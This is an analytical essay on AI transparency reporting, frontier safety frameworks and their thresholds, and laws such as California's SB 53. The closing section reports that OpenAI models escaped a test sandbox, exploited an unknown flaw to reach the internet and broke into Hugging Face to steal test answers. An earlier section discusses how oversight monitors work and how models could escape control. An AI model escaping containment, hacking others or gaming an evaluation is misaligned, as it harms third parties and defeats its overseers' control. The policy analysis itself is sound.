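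The clearest losses are in answers to individual questions. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although the indicators on computing had changed little. AI21 Labs was one of the three highest-scoring companies, so a high total can hide a real loss of openness. Overall, Meta and probably OpenAI seem to have become less open, several others may not have changed much, and the headline fall in scores seems to greatly exaggerate the decline.

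### Participation against comparison

A company can agree to answer open questions at little risk, since it decides what to reveal. Fixed indicators show what it leaves out. Several companies responded very differently to the two instruments in 2025.

| Company | Hiroshima report | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages, the longest | Declined to take part; not scored |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Submitted a report; in the middle group |
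| Google | 28 pages | Submitted a report; in the middle group |
| AI21 Labs | 12 pages | Submitted a report; scored 66 |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Did not submit a report; in the middle group |
| Meta | None, though it helped to design the framework | Submitted a report; in the middle group |
| IBM | None | Submitted a report; scored 95, the highest |

The seven companies in the index's middle group averaged 36. AI21 Labs scored far above that although its Hiroshima report was less than half as long as OpenAI's. Microsoft wrote 60 pages about its practices, more than any other company, but declined to answer the 100 indicators, so readers cannot use the index to compare it with its competitors.

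Participation in the index has also shrunk. The researchers approached 19 companies in 2024, and 14 submitted reports. In 2025 they approached 23, and seven submitted reports. One company that declined did not consider itself an AI developer, and another was too busy. Completing 100 answers in four to six weeks is a lot of work, so the fall may reflect the workload rather than fear of a low score.

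The two instruments differ in too many ways to blame the wording of the questions for all of this. The Hiroshima process has the backing of G7 governments, which companies want to impress, and it welcomes organisations that would have nothing to report about training a large model. The number of reports also rose after the OECD added tick-boxes, which suggests that moderate structure does not drive companies away. It may even help small ones, because deciding what to write in an empty box takes time. People told Bogen and colleagues that the effort of working out what to include in answers to open questions could put companies off participating.

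Fixed questions also let a company know in advance what a complete answer looks like. A developer that wants to improve its disclosure can start with the indicators it fails. The Hiroshima questionnaire provided no such target, so outsiders could not easily see when a careful company's practices were better than others', and that company gained less from its report.

### The dispute over ranking

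Companies have objected strongly to ranking the Hiroshima reports. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria with a sample ranking, and some participants protested. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says they feared that rankings would penalise honesty and deter participation. Ema and colleagues largely sided with the companies and argued that the reports should earn them credit for trying to be transparent.

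Many companies opposed scoring on the grounds that a single ranking ignores differences between businesses, according to slides by Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025). A company that sells only to other businesses may give its customers detailed information under contract and publish very little, so a ranking of public reports would make it look more secretive than it is. A telecoms company that buys its models cannot sensibly answer questions about how it trained them.

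This is a good argument against ranking all the Hiroshima reports together, but a weaker one against comparing similar companies. Bogen and colleagues recommend letting readers filter reports by an organisation's size and role. The index already covers only companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. One company that declined to take part in 2025 argued that this type of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses. Yet the three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

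Whether a ranking penalises honesty depends on what it awards points for. The index rewards disclosure, so a developer gets the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. Customers may still avoid a developer with alarming results, but they could do that without a ranking. The drawback is that the score doesn't measure safety. A developer earns a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would act, however high that level is, and the same for publishing an organisation chart.

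The worry about participation is more serious, and how much it matters depends on what readers assume about companies that stay out. Suppose four companies would score 80, 60, 40 and 20, and customers assume that each company that stays out would get the average score of all those that do. If all four stay out, customers assume 50 for each, so the two best companies gain by joining. The assumed score for the other two then drops to 30, so the company that would score 40 joins as well. Customers can then tell that the one company still out is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if customers don't notice which companies are missing, or if they accept that a company was too busy to take part.

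In practice, the index does not rely on customers to draw this conclusion. In 2025 it used public documents to score six companies that had not submitted reports, so staying out did not protect them from a low score. But it left out ten others it had approached, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, so these companies avoided a score by staying out.

Ema and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. The index shows a hint of this. The five companies it covers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reward for a high one. The scores could also be close because similar companies with similar lawyers make similar choices.

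The obvious defence against this kind of gaming is to change the indicators before companies learn to satisfy them with little effort, as Wan and colleagues did when they stopped giving points for vague descriptions of capabilities. But each change makes it harder to tell whether a company has improved since the last edition. Only nine indicators are unchanged since 2024, so the 2025 index is much more useful for comparing companies with one another than for tracking a company's progress over time.

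Some companies may also dislike rankings because, as Bogen and colleagues note, comparison would expose gaps in their practices. The OECD has not published a ranking, but version 2.0 makes one easier to produce because a journalist could quickly count the ticked boxes. Such a ranking would reward companies for ticking boxes, even though the OECD does not verify the answers. If it ignored the text beside the boxes, it would be much worse than the sample ranking that companies rejected in Tokyo.

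## Do frontier developers mean the same thing by the same safety terms?

Frontier developers wrote their own safety frameworks, but the frameworks are much alike. Most list the same few dangers, and most promise to test for them, add safeguards and hold back a model if the safeguards fall short. Developers agree less on what the terms mean. Three leading developers each name a level at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon and a level at which AI speeds up AI research, but they set these levels in different places and promise different things once a model reaches them.

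### How the terms spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind's first version dates from 17 May 2024, according to the AGORA policy database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish similar policies, and four more joined later.

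By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by March 2025. The count excludes IBM and Samsung, which had published similar documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the other six, which had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

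For the March and December editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), researchers checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks in March 2025 | Frameworks in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
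| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 |

Every developer promises safeguards, oversight and updates, but fewer commit to elements that could force them to give up a product, such as conditions for halting development. Counting how many developers include each element doesn't distinguish firm promises from vague ones.

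### Did the Seoul commitments cause the convergence?

The Seoul summit probably explains why so many companies published frameworks, but not why the frameworks look alike. METR first found the nine elements in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions months before the summit. Google DeepMind also published before the summit, but may have timed its first version for it. When METR checked the nine later frameworks for its March 2025 edition, most contained the same elements.

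Developers also borrowed from one another directly. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which risks to track. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, helped write the framework for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

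The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the Seoul summit made companies publish frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks came after it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. But companies already planning a framework had less reason to refuse to sign, and six signatories broke the promise. After the summit, hesitant companies had a public commitment to keep and earlier policies to copy.

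### Help with biological weapons

Nearly every framework covers this danger, so it is a fair test of whether developers mean the same thing by the same terms. The table compares the main level in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

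| Developer and level | Wording, in brief | Baseline | Evidence that counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: non-novel chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None in the definition | A reasoned case that draws on tests; Anthropic does not fix the tests in advance | Safeguards at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests |
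| OpenAI: High | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Automated tests with preset trigger scores, and expert studies if needed; an internal group weighs all the evidence | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | "Early warning evaluations", expert assessment and other information | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before outside release, and a recommended level of security |

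Suppose a model can coach a biology student through growing a known pathogen but can't help spread it. OpenAI's definition covers creating the threat, so the model could reach High. Anthropic's definition also includes deploying the weapon, so its staff could reasonably conclude that the model falls short. Google DeepMind's staff would have to estimate how much extra harm attackers would do, which depends partly on how many people would try.

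All three definitions depend on a word of degree, such as "significantly" or "meaningfully", without a number. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A developer could defend the vagueness by arguing that nobody can reliably measure that percentage. But with definitions this vague, two honest companies with identical test results could disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

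#### Uplift compared with what?

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives an attacker, so it depends on what the attacker could do without the model. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, a 6% chance with AI models that anyone can now download, and a 7% chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is 6 percentage points when measured against the 2021 tools, but 1 point when measured against the downloadable models.

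OpenAI's 2021 baseline would give the larger figure. Amazon's level, which METR quotes, requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. If free AI models count as tools, Amazon's level gets harder to reach each time someone releases a better one. The most capable free models could then make a new model look harmless by comparison, even as novices become more dangerous overall. A fixed baseline avoids this, but eventually almost every good model will exceed the tools of 2021 by a wide margin, and the level will no longer help developers tell models apart.

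#### Different promises at the higher level

Anthropic and OpenAI also each define a higher level for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's applies when a well-funded team could use a model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred specialists, and so make a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Here Anthropic does give a baseline, the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's Critical level applies when a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out all the laboratory work on a biological threat without human help.

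The descriptions overlap, but the developers promise different responses. OpenAI promises to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on early detection. Google DeepMind has no higher CBRN level, but in April 2026 it added a lower one, a "tracked capability level", for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The new levels are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post that Google DeepMind later updated.

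### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers worry that a model able to speed up research could bring on the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Their definitions of this ability differ even more than their definitions for biological weapons.

| Developer and level | Wording, in brief | Baseline | Evidence that counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | The expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace, without significant AI help | Progress that Anthropic observes or expects | Ambitious security projects, full logs of critical development work, alignment tests, and published risk reports with outside review |
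| OpenAI: High | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Tests and overall judgement | Security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | AI research is fully automated | Progress in 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | A halt in further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
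| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates | Tests, and Google's own record of progress | A safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The cost of the human team | The same | The same, with stricter recommended security |

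Anthropic's number is easy to misread. It gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. More generally, if a normal year multiplies capability inputs by *g*, a year at *k* times the normal speed multiplies them by

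*g*ᵏ

At three times the normal speed, the gain is 9³, or 729. That would satisfy the speed condition in Anthropic's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, which on the same scale is 9⁵, or about 59,000. OpenAI could still declare Critical if it had a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold speed-up was "substantial".

Doubling the rate of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort may yield less than twice the progress. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that the wording could mean either, and the company clarified the definition about five weeks later. A term shared by twelve companies probably needs even more explanation.

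#### Observed or expected

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model.

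Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development, with a measurable result. Under this wording, a company in Anthropic's position could truthfully report that it had not reached the level. A reader who compared the two companies might conclude that Anthropic's research was further ahead, when the difference came from the tense of a verb. People can also disagree about whether a model meets a single definition. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

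### When the same word means something else

"Critical" is the most misleading shared word. OpenAI uses it for its top level, where development halts. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels", and its critical level for CBRN is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. If both companies announced a model with "critical" biological capability, OpenAI would be describing a much more dangerous model.

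Developers also differ in whether a "threshold" measures what a model can do. METR counts xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, but the biology and chemistry limit it quotes from xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. A very capable model can pass if it reliably refuses to answer. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, to learn what an attacker who got past the safeguards could do. xAI is rating the model with its safeguards and OpenAI is rating it without them, which is the mismatch between scales A and B in the earlier coordination game.

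Developers also base their thresholds on harms of different sizes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms, such as threats to human existence, and notes that it isn't using the term's legal definition. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same term for an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A company could therefore truthfully deny a catastrophic risk under its own definition while facing one under the law's.

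Developers also disagree about what to do when they cannot tell whether a model has reached a level. After testing cyber ability, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models only as High. The promised halt applies to models that reach Critical, and being unable to rule out a level is different from finding that a model has reached it. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's research threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. That was sensible, because a threshold offers little protection if a developer can keep going until someone proves that its model has crossed it.

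#### What competitors do

All three developers leave room to take account of other companies' models. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, one more such model may add little risk. They attach different conditions to this argument:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it judges that this does not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.
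- Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.
- Google DeepMind lists competitors' capabilities and safeguards among several factors in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's conditions are the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether the company has made a public acknowledgement. But if every company cited its competitors' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, safeguards could weaken across the industry. OpenAI's rule slows this by requiring its safeguards to be "more protective" than the competitor's, though that could mean only slightly more.

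### What the frameworks leave out

An Oxford-led study by Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established risk management standards, including the one for medical devices. Its findings explain some of these mismatches. The frameworks tend not to define risk. OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, while others only imply it. Developers also rarely explain why they chose a threshold. Anthropic had been one of the most open about this, explaining that it loosely modelled its safety levels on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials.

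It is also unclear whether a company's risk levels mean the same thing across different dangers. Developers do not show that "High" for biology and "High" for cyber attacks represent similar combinations of likelihood and severity. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. This limit applies whatever causes the failure, so an engineer can compare the risk from a weak wing with the risk from a faulty engine.

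AI developers don't have the failure records needed to support a number like that, but they could still define risk and give reasons for their thresholds without any new science.

The standards also have gaps. They describe how to look for risks without naming any, whereas frameworks name specific dangers and tie them to actions. Some developers run quick tests first and use the results to trigger deeper ones, which Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in general standards. They also rarely found provisions like OpenAI's for outsiders to stress-test safeguards. The general risk standards they examined do not explicitly cover channels for reporting serious incidents, which some frameworks include.

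### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues measured the gaps more systematically. They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two other researchers reviewed all the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

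Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the gap therefore comes from companies lacking practices that at least one competitor has already written down, so immature science cannot fully explain it.

The weakest areas were basic ones:

- No developer scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody had identified before.
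- All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.
- Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI mostly described research still to do.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

The totals are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues took them from industries with decades of experience and describe them as aspirational. They also scored only what companies wrote, so a developer with careful staff and a short framework would do badly, while one that broke its promises could do well. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

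Two of SaferAI's connections call for some caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Its staff also worked on the Oxford-led comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues disclose the G42 connection and publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42's score is justified.

### The industry's attempt to settle its terms

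The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which several of these developers belong, recognised part of the problem. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, it acknowledged that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology. Its taxonomy sorts them by method (standardised benchmarks, simulated attacks and controlled trials with people) and by objective:

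- A *maximal capability evaluation* estimates the most that a model could do before the developer adds safeguards.
- A *safeguard evaluation* measures what harmful ability remains once the safeguards are in place.
- An *uplift study* compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as web search.

If xAI used these terms to label its 1-in-20 limit as a safeguard evaluation, and OpenAI used them to label its tests without refusals as maximal capability evaluations, readers could tell them apart. The definition of an uplift study is less helpful because it lets each developer choose what the comparison group may use, so two studies that follow it could use different baselines.

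There is little sign that members adopted the names. OpenAI calls its tests "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", and sorts them by cost and depth instead of by whether safeguards are on. Google DeepMind's framework cites the Forum's technical reports but uses its own terms, such as "early warning evaluations" and "alert thresholds".

The practice is more widespread than the names for it. In December 2025, METR found that seven developers intended to draw out a model's full ability in tests: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All except G42 were Forum members. Their membership is weak evidence that the taxonomy influenced them, because the Forum drew on its members' safety experts to write it and may have described what they already did. Members are also mostly large companies that can afford such tests.

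### Useful structure or empty headings?

On a hopeful reading, developers have agreed on a structure first and will fill in the content later. The shared headings are already useful. METR could compare twelve companies' promises because the companies wrote about the same subjects, and readers can now see that OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A developer that wants to improve can also find a competitor's stronger wording under the same heading, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's reports.

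A less hopeful reading is that the headings were easy to agree on because they commit developers to little. METR found some form of oversight in all twelve frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues' median score for governance was 20%. The two studies measured different things, so the results don't conflict, but a reader who saw only METR's count would greatly overestimate how much the companies agree. As in the earlier coordination game, developers seem more willing to adopt a common list of dangers than a common threshold that would rank them.

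The less hopeful reading fits the thresholds better on present evidence. Three years after the first framework, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have no common baseline for either term. The hopeful reading would be better supported if later versions began to use the same baselines or numbers.

Security is an early example. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to a scale for protecting model weights developed by RAND, a US research organisation. Because the scale came from an outside body, neither company had to accept a competitor's terms. Both recommend that the whole industry adopt roughly the fourth level on the scale for AI that can automate AI research. However, Anthropic does not commit to meeting that level alone, and Google DeepMind may accept a lower one if it judges it adequate.

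## What happens when law enforces terms that developers wrote themselves?

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, so a developer that broke its own framework risked criticism but no fine. California, New York and the European Union have since given such documents some legal force. Lawmakers still leave most of the content, including the capability thresholds, to developers. A state can therefore fine a developer for breaking a rule that the developer chose and may later change.

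### What California requires

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators;
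- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

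SB 53 sets the size of the harm that a framework must address at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. It doesn't set the level of model capability at which a developer must act. The framework only has to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", so two developers could set very different thresholds for cyber risk and both comply. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law standardises the topics companies must cover and lets each company choose its own scale for measuring risk.

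The law is stricter about release reports. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, at a time when each company decided for itself when a report was due. SB 53 now sets the deadline. It also defines "frontier model" by computing power, so a company's own use of the term no longer determines which models count. A system card satisfies the law if it contains the required information.

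Developers still decide when they have modified a model enough to need a new report, though they must explain in their frameworks how they decide. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case from February 2026. Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

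### The European code and New York's law

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and the part closest to a template is its Model Documentation Form. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's main headings, including technical specifications, intended uses, training methods, data sources, and energy and computing use.

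The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign the code to record all the information listed in its form, but using the form is optional. They must give the relevant parts to the Commission's AI Office on request, and to businesses that build on the model, normally within 14 days. The code encourages but does not require them to publish any of it. The form could therefore help a regulator compare models without helping the public, which is roughly the reverse of what a model card does.

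A separate chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models. Signatories must write a safety framework and send the AI Office an unredacted copy, then submit a report on each model before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the framework must contain quantifiable risk tiers, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached, and forecasts of when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to a regulator.

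OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the GPAI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and enforcement focused on whether they follow the code.

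The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models, order recalls and impose fines. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

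| | California's SB 53 | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer, in quantifiable tiers that it must justify |
| Who sees the full framework | The public, apart from redactions that the developer must explain | The AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
| When the model report is due | At or before release | Before release |
| Who enforces | The Attorney General, in court | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
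| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute was about how to read one row of a table.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes a model that writes software and can work through long tasks with tools. It reports that the model was the first to pass the company's preset scores on all three of its main cyber tests. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, for example, while its predecessor had managed 8. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that level out, though it did not consider the results proof.

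OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what follows from that rating. OpenAI divides the row into three columns:

| Column | Contents of the "High" row for cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risk | More automated attacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around OpenAI's controls could weaken its ability to manage all other risks |
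| Safeguards | Among others, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" |

Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm.

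The Midas Project took the columns to mean that a model meeting the threshold in the first needs every safeguard in the third, and that the middle column only explains why. On this reading, OpenAI needed safeguards against misalignment before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company, because the model was rated High. The group concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

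OpenAI read the middle column as a condition. In a system card note, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It promised to make this explicit in a later version.

#### Which reading is better?

The Midas Project has the stronger textual argument. The safeguards column already states one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so that was the obvious place for a second one about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and reached the same view, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

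But the ambiguity predates this release, so OpenAI did not invent it as an excuse. When the framework came out in April 2025, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that it was unclear whether the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading also makes some practical sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has little chance of escaping its developer's control. The critique also weakens OpenAI's position, though, because the company had ten months to fix a problem that a reader had spotted at once.

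Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench and, its spokesperson told Nolan, on the judgement of internal experts. Other evidence in the system card points both ways:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
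- OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks.
- The security company Irregular tested the model on a set of multi-stage cyber scenarios, and it solved none of them.

OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the model's cyber and autonomy abilities in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cyber risk because it could not rule that level out. It had no good test for autonomy either, but there it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards, which let it proceed. A company that writes its own framework can decide whether uncertainty is a reason to require safeguards.

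#### What a shared definition would have settled

If all developers had agreed that a model has long-range autonomy when it can pursue a harmful goal for 24 hours without human help, the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex would have been narrower. But that definition would not have shown whether the safeguards depended on autonomy. That question was about how the columns of a table relate to each other, and a template with separate boxes for "applies when" and "reason" would have made the answer clear.

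An agreed test for long-range autonomy would have helped more than either. The choice between the readings mattered so much because nobody could measure that ability. If a test had shown that the model had it, both readings would have required the safeguards. If a test had shown that it didn't, OpenAI could probably have satisfied even the stricter reading, because its framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that can show a misaligned model is safe.

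Neither a definition nor a test would have settled whether OpenAI's existing safeguards were good enough. The company had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but it checked the records afterwards instead of blocking harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. That admission is unusually frank. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may have encouraged it, although OpenAI also discussed weaknesses in earlier system cards.

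#### Did anyone enforce the law?

There is no public sign of enforcement. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan returned to the dispute in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), and mentioned no enforcement action. The state can collect a penalty only through a civil lawsuit, which would normally be public, but an investigation could begin and end without outsiders knowing.

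A lawsuit would raise questions that the statute leaves open. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. OpenAI's belief in its own reading might therefore protect what it wrote about the safeguards but not its decision to go without them. A court would also have to decide whether a note in a system card can clarify a framework or instead changes it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

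OpenAI could lawfully have amended the clause before the release, which is why Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". The law requires a developer only to choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it until it changes the plan.

### The Hugging Face break-in and a request for stricter law

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a closed test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked Nolan where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy.

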